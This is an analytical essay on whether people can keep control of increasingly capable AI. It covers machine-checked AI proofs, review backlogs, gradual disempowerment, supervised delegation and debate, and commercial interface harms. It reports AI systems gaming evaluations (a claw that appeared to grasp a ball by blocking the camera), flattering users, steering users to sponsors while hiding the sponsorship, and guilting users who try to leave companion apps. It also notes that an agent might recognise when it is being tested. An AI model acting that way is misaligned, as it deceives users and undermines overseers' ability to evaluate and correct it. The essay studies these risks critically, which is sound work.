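The clearest examples of results whose derivation people can't follow come from recent mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large tables, both are sums of enormous numbers of products. Mathematicians know shortcuts for calculating the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable ones.

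According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some positive constant *c*. A polynomial *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, leads to the same conclusion.

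A patient reader can understand that statement in a few minutes, but the proof fills 70 pages. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." A day later, Aaronson, a specialist in this field, could offer only a first impression of the techniques.

People can be confident in the theorem anyway, because Anthropic also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. Three independently built checkers accepted it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Some Lean proofs are far too long for a person to read. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears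 on how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading that proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

People have verified a result when a reliable procedure confirms it, and they understand it when somebody can explain why it holds and what would change if the assumptions did. Lean can confirm the statement in a formal file, but people still have to check that this statement is what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found a mismatch between a Lean proof and its accompanying paper on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who studied the paper to learn why the checked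 proof works would have been studying the wrong argument.

To control a proved result, people need to understand what it states and assumes more than how it was proved. Suppose the council's agent supplies a machine-checked proof that, under its delivery schedule, the care home's tank never falls below ten days' supply. The officer doesn't need to follow the proof but does need to know its assumptions, because a proof that assumes lorries always arrive within 48 hours of an order is no help in a week of snow. Instead of checking the calculations, the officer checks the assumptions, which are fewer and which somebody in the town can probably judge.

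A checkable result can also include a limit on how much better the answer could have been. In 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Researchers soon proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's was the shortest. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recommends that practical systems report such bounds with their plans. The council's agent could propose a plan costing £190,000 and prove that no combination of the offers it received would cost less than £187,000. The officer would then know that a different choice among those offers could save at most £3,000, without knowing how the agent had searched. The bound would not cover merchants the agent never contacted.

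Understanding a result matters more when people need to adapt it or answer for it. In October, AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems are. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose it, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that people who solve a problem also share their thought process, which is often more valuable than the solution. An officer who knows only that a plan was best under September's assumptions can't revise it in January without going back to the agent.

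People can sometimes come to understand a machine's result afterwards, and better interfaces for reading formal proofs may help. Aaronson quotes three researchers who took the main ideas for a faster network algorithm from an AI model, carefully verified them, and simplified the argument.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, now tries to ensure that authors understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, so they may be unable to answer basic questions about their own work. For the 2027 conference, STOC requires human authors to put their names to each paper, take responsibility for it and explain it in a 20- to 30-minute video. These rules respond to AI in general rather than to the VP ≠ VNP proofs, which appeared three weeks after the submission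 deadline.

The rules resemble a tracing condition applied to theorems, since they require someone to understand the result and take responsibility for it. A video is a limited test of understanding, though, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote.

### Work that outruns its reviewers

STOC expected perhaps 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. It lists 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. Aaronson (2026) wrote on 8 November, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, that long-standing problems were being solved too fast to write about each one. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP came later that month, and OpenAI published nine more papers the day after the VP ≠ VNP proof, according to Root.cz.

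If a machine produces *m* decisions a day that need review and people can review only *r*, the backlog grows by *m* − *r* every day. With 40 decisions and 5 reviews a day, 700 decisions are waiting after 20 working days. Training the reviewers to read twice as fast would reduce the backlog only to 600.

A backlog of theorems does little harm, because a true theorem stays true however long people take to check it. The council's winter fuel contract can usually wait until Wednesday, too. But other decisions take effect immediately. In 2010, high-frequency trading programs got into a feedback loop and sent American share prices crashing within minutes. A designer can make a machine wait for people or stop automatically at limits they set beforehand, but either can be expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight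 will lose ground to companies that hand more decisions to AI.

### Wanting what the machine has led people to want

An agent that explains everything clearly and waits for approval could still reduce people's control if its advice gradually changed what they asked for. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) therefore conclude in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that alignment with human intent is not enough for safety.

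According to this argument, an intent-aligned system looks for actions that people will judge to fit their intentions. But those intentions depend partly on people's surroundings, which a capable system can change. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't. Simple, predictable wants are also easier to satisfy than complicated ones. A system that optimises for approval will therefore tend to simplify what people want, unless something discourages it.

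Yan's experiment offers some support for the claim about feelings, since people felt highly in control even under the design that protected them least. The inference from simple wants to systems that simplify people is weaker. A system gains from changing someone's wants only if its training rewards it for that person's later approval, and one that developers reward for each answer separately has much less to gain.

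A simulation by Mitelut and colleagues suggests that an adviser's influence on a person could matter even when it is only a side effect of the advice. A simulated person chose among four actions 10,000 times. All four had the same average reward, and random events slightly changed how much the person valued each. The person kept using all four. The researchers then added an adviser that recommended the action it rated most valuable. Each recommendation also nudged the value the person placed on that action by 1/200 as much as the random events did, and the person eventually chose only one action.

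Such a small nudge can matter because nudges in a constant direction add up, while random pushes partly cancel. Typically, *n* random pushes of size 1 move a value by about √*n*, or 100 after 10,000 steps. Over the same 10,000 steps, nudges of 0.005 in a constant direction add up to 50. However, the simulation assumes that advice raises the value of whatever the adviser recommends, and that the person never gets bored or asks a friend for advice. It shows that weak influence can remove options, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

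Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to preserve agency as a separate objective. They define agency as "the future availability of (preferably many) options and freedoms that lead to well-being". A person needs several worthwhile goals to choose from and the means to achieve the chosen one. If *f*(*gᵢ*) is the value of goal *i*, taking account of how achievable it is, then agency is the sum:

*F* = Σ *f*(*gᵢ*)

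A plain sum would let a large gain in one goal compensate for losing all the others. To prevent this, the system multiplies a goal's new value by a penalty factor, ζ, if that value has declined. It then maximises the sum of two scores, one for how well an action fits the person's intent and one for how well it preserves agency.

The penalty, as written, fails in the case it is meant for. If three goals are worth 10 each, and an action raises one to 40 and eliminates the other two, the agency score rises from 30 to 40, because multiplying the eliminated goals' value of zero by ζ still gives zero. Subtracting the size of each loss would fix this, since the score would then fall from 30 to 20 (40 − 20).

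Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly do the scoring, because people can't trace all the effects of an action. The more serious difficulty is that a council that can't judge its agent's advice would then rely on a machine to judge which freedoms the council will miss. Their more practical suggestion is to check actions against established rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people can at least read. The council could adopt similarly plain rules, such as keeping two suppliers and discussing one option each year that the agent didn't recommend.

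People have always shaped one another's wants. Teachers do this, and nobody thinks their pupils have lost control. The definition handles this case fairly well, because good teaching usually leaves pupils with more options. It is less helpful when people give up an option for good reasons, as when a council rules out the dirtiest fuel. Losing options is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself prove that anyone has lost control. Providers may also shape users' wants deliberately, for profit, which is a different problem.

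### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a whole society could lose control even if each AI system did what its owner asked. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and also because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
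3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harming people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If they fail together, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and in the United States about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues also point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Similarly, a town council that got most of its money from one automated data centre would have less reason to keep residents content, though they could still vote.

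The evidence from oil is suggestive but mixed. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Rentier states are also an incomplete test of the claim, since they all still need people to run the police and the ministries.

Retired people are a better counterexample. Most do little paid work, yet elected governments are attentive to their needs because they vote. The discussion of security forces in *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a reply. A government can't easily ignore an election while human police and soldiers might refuse its orders, and automated forces would weaken that check. The reply is plausible, but it makes the argument depend heavily on automating the use of force and less on automating ordinary work.

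Another objection is that institutions can correct each other, as when states regulate markets. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same connections between institutions can spread harm, citing the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and public attitudes. Corrections can also shift the burden elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend more on the state just as it comes to depend less on them. Checks and balances can therefore fail, but these examples don't show that they usually will, and many governments did eventually restrict tobacco.

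Lee (2021), in *Are We Losing Control?*, argues that people have no control over technology to lose. In Lee's view, technology evolves much as fishing boats once did, when builders copied the boats that came back and not the ones lost at sea. Engineers supply the variations but don't determine the outcome. Lee still thinks people can slowly nudge the process. Gradual disempowerment therefore remains possible, because that influence could weaken.

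The argument shows that a serious risk exists more convincingly than it shows how likely that risk is. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the risk, for example by tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and what share of major corporate decisions they make. They also discuss requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue, but regard limits on AI's influence mostly as temporary measures. The more value is lost to a limit, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind.

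### Supervising a more capable delegate

Supervised delegation is a possible middle course between using advanced AI as a simple tool and letting it pursue its own goals. A delegate uses its own judgement to carry out a task, but tries to do only what its principal intends within that task. It may decline to do something unlawful, but it doesn't act when its principal has told it not to. It also doesn't take useful steps outside the task or prevent its principal from making bad choices. For example, a delegate might suggest a three-year fuel contract to the council but wouldn't sign one without being asked.

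Developers would keep training delegates on users' evaluations and would mark down actions that exceeded the task, even welcome ones. This is sensible because the officer can more easily judge whether an action was part of the task than what its effects will be in ten years. But evaluations become less reliable as machines improve. In one experiment, people rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

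AI could help people supervise these machines. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which is more convincing. The hope is that the person can recognise a flaw when the opposing system points it out, even if they couldn't have found it alone. The method fails if the opposing system can't find the flaw either, or if the person can't tell a valid criticism from a false one.

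Proof checkers are the best evidence that a simple supervisor can check a much more capable machine. A checker couldn't have discovered any of the November proofs, but it can reject a false step in them. Anthropic's command classifier is a less exact example, since it caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. In both cases, checking was much easier than doing the work, but nobody has a comparable checker for questions such as whether a town will regret a contract.

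### Limits on capability

If supervision can't keep up, developers could hold capability back. AI companies could agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would need a measure that every company could apply consistently.

One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ* to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

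However, perplexity misses much of what makes an agent capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, can make an agent better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its agents became harder to supervise.

This is an objection to using perplexity as the measure, and it doesn't refute the case for limits. It suggests that a limit meant to preserve control should be based on a more direct measure of control, because two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in how many of their faults people can catch.

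### Testing whether control scales

Researchers could plant faults in the work of successive models, give reviewers whatever tools and AI assistance they wanted, and record how many faults the reviewers corrected in time. If reviewers still corrected 90% after several generations of better models, that would be good evidence that people can keep control as machines become more capable. If the rate fell with each generation, or if the AI assistants missed the same faults as the reviewers, that would be evidence that control fails beyond some level of capability. The test is limited because researchers can plant only faults they understand, and a capable agent might recognise that it is being tested.

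Studying changes in what people want would take longer. Some councils could use an agent that recommends one plan, and others an agent that only lists the options. After five winters, researchers could compare how many alternatives each group still considered and could still carry out. If the first group had stopped considering alternatives that the second still found worthwhile, the first group's approval of its agents' plans would be poor evidence of control.

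The easiest way to test dependence is to interrupt it. The council could buy one month's fuel each winter without the agent, and see whether its staff still knew how and whether merchants would still deal with them. Larger institutions can be tested by seeing what happens when elected people overrule an AI system's advice. If the outcome changes and the institution keeps working, people still have some control over the system. If officials find ways round the decision, or nobody dares to make one because services would collapse, the formal authority to overrule the system gives elected people little control.

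## Interfaces designed for commercial ends

Providers have to earn money, and a common worry is that the interfaces that earn the most will leave people with less control than they think they have. As an argument, it runs:

1. An interface fixes much of what people can see a machine doing and what they can tell it to do.
2. Providers design interfaces to raise revenue.
3. Some designs that raise revenue reduce people's control.
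4. Competition and law don't fully correct this.
5. People often don't notice the reduction.
6. Therefore, people lose control that they believe they still have.

The conclusion depends on the premise that people don't notice what they are giving up. If they did, they might be making a fair trade, like someone who takes the bus and lets the driver choose the route.

Versions of the argument predate ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* collected experts' predictions in 2022. The largest group thought that powerful interests ran the digital world and had little incentive to let people control it. One respondent, the communication professor Steve Jones, expected few companies to give users much control, partly to keep the uses of their products profitable. Researchers have since tested several of the premises behind these opinions.

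### What an interface fixes

*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviewed 27 articles on harmful designs. One, a 2023 study of ChatGPT, examined a default setting that allowed OpenAI to use people's chats to train future models. To opt out, users had to either give up their chat history or find a request hidden in a page of frequently asked questions, which let them keep it. None of the study's participants managed the second option.

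A default can influence what people do even if nobody hides the alternative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. If nine in ten of them kept a default setting, OpenAI would have chosen that setting for over a billion people. Anthropic made such a choice for many of its customers when it turned on automatic approval by default.

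A text box lets people ask for things even if the designer never thought to provide them. The council's officer, for example, can ask the agent for a table of every offer. But the officer has to think of asking, and some information will stay hidden whatever the officer types, such as a commission that the provider has kept out of the agent's records.

No one chose the chat assistant on the basis of tests showing that it gave people good control. In 2021, alignment researchers at Anthropic who wanted a system for studying safety described a general-purpose assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless. They got a language model to imitate one by showing it sample conversations. Their paper cites no research on interface design and does not argue that chat is the best way to use a model. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in 2022, and chat became the usual way to use AI.

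According to Ibrahim and colleagues, analyses of ChatGPT's success regularly credit its plain interface. In a sense, then, users chose chat. They are good at judging whether a product is easy to start using, but worse at judging whether it lets them see and correct what a model does, because most have had little to compare chat with.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, the system covered 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used it. The income is still less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, so OpenAI has plenty of room to seek more.

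The company also sells subscriptions, business services and developer access, and it argues that advertising helps keep a free version available. A free version substantially benefits people who can't pay. Providers care about things other than revenue, but the premise requires only that revenue influences their designs, and a company that ignored revenue wouldn't last long. The kind of revenue a provider depends on matters more, as the council's agent illustrates.

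| What the provider earns from | How this can favour the council's control | How this can work against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the agent | A council that directs its agent well is likely to renew | A council that can't move its records elsewhere also renews |
| A charge for each task | The provider has no reason to prefer one merchant | The provider earns more if the agent does unnecessary work |
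| Commission from merchants | The council may pay less rent and afford a better agent | The provider earns more if the agent favours merchants that pay |

Any of these arrangements can cause harm, though none has to. A provider that charges rent still has the simplest reason to give the council what it wants. A provider that takes commission serves both the council and the merchant that pays it, and their interests conflict whenever the council would have chosen a different merchant.

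### Manipulative patterns in conversation

A dark pattern, or manipulative pattern, is a design that exploits people's habits of thought to steer them against their own interests. On a shopping website, it might be a pre-ticked box or a countdown to the end of an offer. A chatbot can instead steer people through its wording, which it can adapt to each person.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, studied five dark patterns: flattering users, favouring particular brands, claiming human feelings or experiences, quietly altering content beyond what the user asked for, and giving harmful advice. They cite an earlier test, DarkBench, which found dark patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models. DarkBench used prompts written to bring out such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower.

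A chatbot can also show these patterns without anyone designing them, because a model can learn them in training. Flattery is the best-documented example.

### Flattery learned from users' ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

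A small change in the weight given to accuracy over user ratings can change what a model learns. Suppose training maximises *wA* + (1 − *w*)*U*, where *A* is a score for accuracy, *U* is the user's rating and *w* is the weight on accuracy. If a flattering answer loses 2 points of accuracy but gains 5 points of rating, the total changes by 5 − 7*w*, so training favours flattery whenever *w* is below 5/7, or about 0.71. Lowering *w* from 0.75 to 0.70 would be enough to make training favour the flattering answer.

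Before the release, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company released it because of the users' response, began withdrawing it three days later, and afterwards said the decision to release it was wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

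Milder flattery is common and harder to notice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' replies contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases. Part of the gap may arise because strangers on Reddit are harsher than a friend would be.

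In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The flattering model left people about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports similar results from three experiments with 2,405 people.

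This is good evidence that a design can please people while making their judgement worse. A council officer who asks whether a three-year contract is wise needs an agent that will sometimes say no, but if the provider trains the agent on officers' ratings, the agent may learn to agree with them instead.

### Emotional pressure from companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Many earn money from subscriptions, add-ons or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. Users quite often say goodbye before they leave, and an app can detect this and respond.

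De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations and say goodbye after a few messages. In 37% of the conversations, the app replied with one of six tactics for keeping the user in the chat, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

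In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is for the most effective case, and because people normally do very little after saying goodbye, even a few extra messages make a large multiple. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves more.

Saying goodbye works as a verbal stop control. These apps don't disable it, since anyone can close the window, but they make it less effective for people who treat the app as a companion. The same study found that manipulative farewells also made people more likely to want to quit the app and to speak badly of it, so whether the tactic benefits the companies depends on how soon people act on those intentions.

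### Advertising and sponsored recommendations

An advertisement beside an answer has a very different effect from a recommendation inside it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep. They secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

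| How the interface promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chat that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

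The detection score is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Showing sponsored books first in the chat made no significant difference to how often people chose them compared with search, but persuasion more than doubled the rate. Because sponsorship was assigned at random, the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, so the increase came from the persuasion.

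Whether the readers were worse off is less clear. When offered a dollar in place of their book, readers the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it was about 5 percentage points lower. But a free book is a small matter, and a sponsored product in a shop often costs more.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models to act as a travel assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and suggested, without insisting, that the models favour those airlines. Each model then had to choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

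The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight fairly rarely, but in a related test it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test with ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, and two models from OpenAI. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. The council could give its agent the same instruction in September.

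However, the test involved only two flights, and the model was given both. An agent that has written to forty merchants chooses which of them to put in the table. A user also has to know that a table would help. In another test, Maier and colleagues had someone in financial distress ask for help from an assistant sponsored by payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted such a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The problem there was that the loans themselves were likely to harm the user, not that a comparison was missing.

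These experiments show what models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors. They don't show that ChatGPT does so, and OpenAI's published rules forbid it. In *ChatGPT లో ప్రకటనలను పరీక్షించడం* (2026), the Telugu edition of its announcement about testing advertisements, OpenAI promises that advertisements won't influence answers and will be labelled and kept separate from them. The rules also bar advertisements for users OpenAI believes are under 18 and near topics such as health and politics. If OpenAI follows these rules, ChatGPT is closer to the chat that only placed books first than to the one that persuaded people.

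But the advertisements do depend on what people write. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages before the system runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI also plans new formats, and Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* quotes its intention to let businesses reach consumers "in more native ways". The separation between answers and advertisements is therefore a policy that the company would have to maintain while looking for ways to earn more.

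### Memory and the cost of leaving

Remembering its user makes an assistant both more useful and harder to replace. Suppose the council's agent has five winters of records about which merchants deliver late and what the councillors mean by "modest". If moving to another provider would cost £8,000 in staff time and early mistakes, the current provider can let its service become worse than a rival's, or its price higher, by up to that amount before the council has a reason to leave.

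Personal data also makes people easier to influence. OpenAI chooses advertisements partly by matching them to a user's past chats. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) warns that a single request can reveal more than the user expects. It cites a 2024 study in which language models inferred personal details and preferences from routine questions.

The evidence about lock-in is thinner than the evidence about flattery or sponsorship. It shows that providers hold valuable data and have a reason to keep it, but not how many people stay with an assistant they would otherwise leave. Some users are also attached to more than their data. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reported something like grief, and exporting their old messages would not have relieved it.

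ChatGPT's users can turn off personalised advertisements, stop the system from using past chats to choose advertisements, and delete their advertising data with one tap. These controls are much better than the hidden request of 2023, but they govern what the company does with its records and don't help users take their history elsewhere.

### Whether people notice

Most people don't notice when a chatbot steers them. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 14.6% of those who used the one that hid its intent.

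Poonsiriwong and colleagues went further by asking people to flag manipulation as it happened. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative patterns. Eighty per cent flagged none of the patterns. Flattery was the hardest to spot. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time.

A separate program that monitored the conversation and warned people at the moment of manipulation reduced the rate at which they followed the manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Asking them to write a response to each warning worked no better, and may have worked worse. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

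The people whom the warnings helped didn't flag more patterns or report greater awareness, so resisting manipulation and recognising it may be different abilities. The labels in the book experiment also suggest this, since people who were given an explicit warning still chose sponsored books 55.5% of the time.

The warned readers complicate the argument's conclusion. Someone who knows that a chatbot is promoting a book, listens to it and chooses the book hasn't lost control they believed they had, any more than a good salesman's customer has. The conclusion applies better to the people who noticed nothing. They are the majority in these experiments, but the experimenters instructed the chatbots to manipulate them, so the results don't show how many users of ordinary products are manipulated without noticing.

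### Exploitation, poor fit and convenience

Some interfaces weaken control by exploiting their users for money, and others because they fit their users poorly, having been designed with a different person in mind. Either kind can draw people in further than they would choose, or lead them to stop using abilities they would want to keep. All four combinations of cause and effect could occur in the council's purchase.

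| | Draws the officer in too far | Lets the officer's abilities lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the officer | The provider charges per message, and its agent keeps suggesting one more round of haggling | The provider hides merchants' replies so that the council can't learn to buy without it |
| Fails to fit the officer | The agent sends an alert for every email, because its designers imagined a full-time buyer | The agent sends only a one-line result, because its designers imagined someone who already knew the market |

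The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better user research may be enough to fix a poor fit, and the provider should welcome it. An exploitative design will tend to come back after any redesign because it earns money. Ibrahim and colleagues judge designs by their effects, not by intentions, because intentions are hard to discover. That is sensible for deciding whether a design is harmful. To decide what to do about it, the council could ask whether fixing the problem would reduce the provider's revenue.

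People may also give up control for good reasons. Pew's experts observed that most people offered some control over their technology hadn't used it. An officer with a school to heat and forty other duties may reasonably accept the agent's defaults, and it would be patronising to call this manipulation.

Another explanation for this observation is that people want the control but can't use it, as with the participants who failed to find ChatGPT's hidden request. Anyone counting requests would have mistaken them for people who didn't care. Convenience is a considered choice when people know roughly what they are giving up and could easily take it back. An officer who has read the default rules and can change them in a minute meets that standard, but an officer who is merely satisfied with rules they have never seen does not.

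### Whether competition corrects the problem

Commercial competition has produced many good controls. In the early 2000s, browser makers competed partly by blocking pop-up advertisements. Maier and colleagues point to price-comparison websites as a likely remedy for sponsored recommendations. One of Pew's respondents, the information scientist Gary Marchionini, expected advances in control to come from smaller companies, such as the one behind Freedom, an app that lets people block services that distract them.

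Customers also pay for control. ChatGPT's more expensive plans carry no advertisements, and Anthropic made advertising in rivals' products the theme of its first Super Bowl campaign. Results in the flight test varied widely, which suggests that customers who cared could find a better model. As a business customer, the council would probably never see an advertisement.

On the free plan, people can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. This is fair in one sense, because somebody has to pay for the computing, but it leaves the people with the least money with either less use or more advertising.

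Competition corrects faults that customers can notice, and most companies measure success by what customers do and say. The usual method is an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. *TourMart* (2026), a study of commissions in AI travel agents, explains the problem with this method. If more travellers book with version B, the test cannot show whether its recommendations suit them better or whether it is better at steering them towards hotels that pay more commission.

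OpenAI's experience in April 2025 was similar, since its test users liked the flattering model. When the company reported in March 2026 that advertisements had caused no loss of trust, it relied on the same kind of measure. The result is reassuring about advertisements that people can see, but it would be much weaker evidence about steering inside the answers, because people can't lose trust over something they haven't noticed.

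Competition corrects crude faults quite well, as the quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows, but it works badly against faults that customers enjoy. If people rate flattering answers 9% higher, a company that removes flattery may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to artificial characters, many invented by other users. It was one of the six apps in the study of farewells, and it faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it. In October 2026 it announced it was bankrupt.

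Attorneys general from 42 American states and territories then objected to a sale of users' chats. In December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that users' data would move with the service, except for the data of people under 18.

The case shows how an interface can mislead people about who receives what they write. A person confiding in a character sees a name, a face and a reply, and nothing in the conversation indicates that what they write is company property that could be sold at auction. Their privacy settings may have worked as described, but the settings covered only one company's use of their words and gave them no say in whether that company would survive. The case doesn't prove that manipulation fails commercially, since companies go bankrupt for many reasons.

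The correction also came late. Lawsuits and regulators can punish a company or limit a sale, and their pressure may have helped protect the children's data, but they can't undo conversations that people would never have had if they had understood where their words were going.

### Law and enforcement

In the United States, the main rule against manipulative interfaces is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on deceptive business practices. Wu and colleagues note that the commission considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective when it depends on undisclosed payments. An assistant that recommended sponsors' flights without disclosing the sponsorship could already be breaking the law.

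The Federal Trade Commission has obtained large settlements over manipulative interfaces. In 2022, Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over designs that led players into unwanted purchases. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made it hard to cancel. The commission has had less success with general rules. In 2025, a court struck down its "click to cancel" rule because of flaws in how it had adopted the rule.

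California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Among other duties, operators must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. These reminders address the risk of users becoming too involved, but they won't do much about messages that make users feel guilty when they try to leave.

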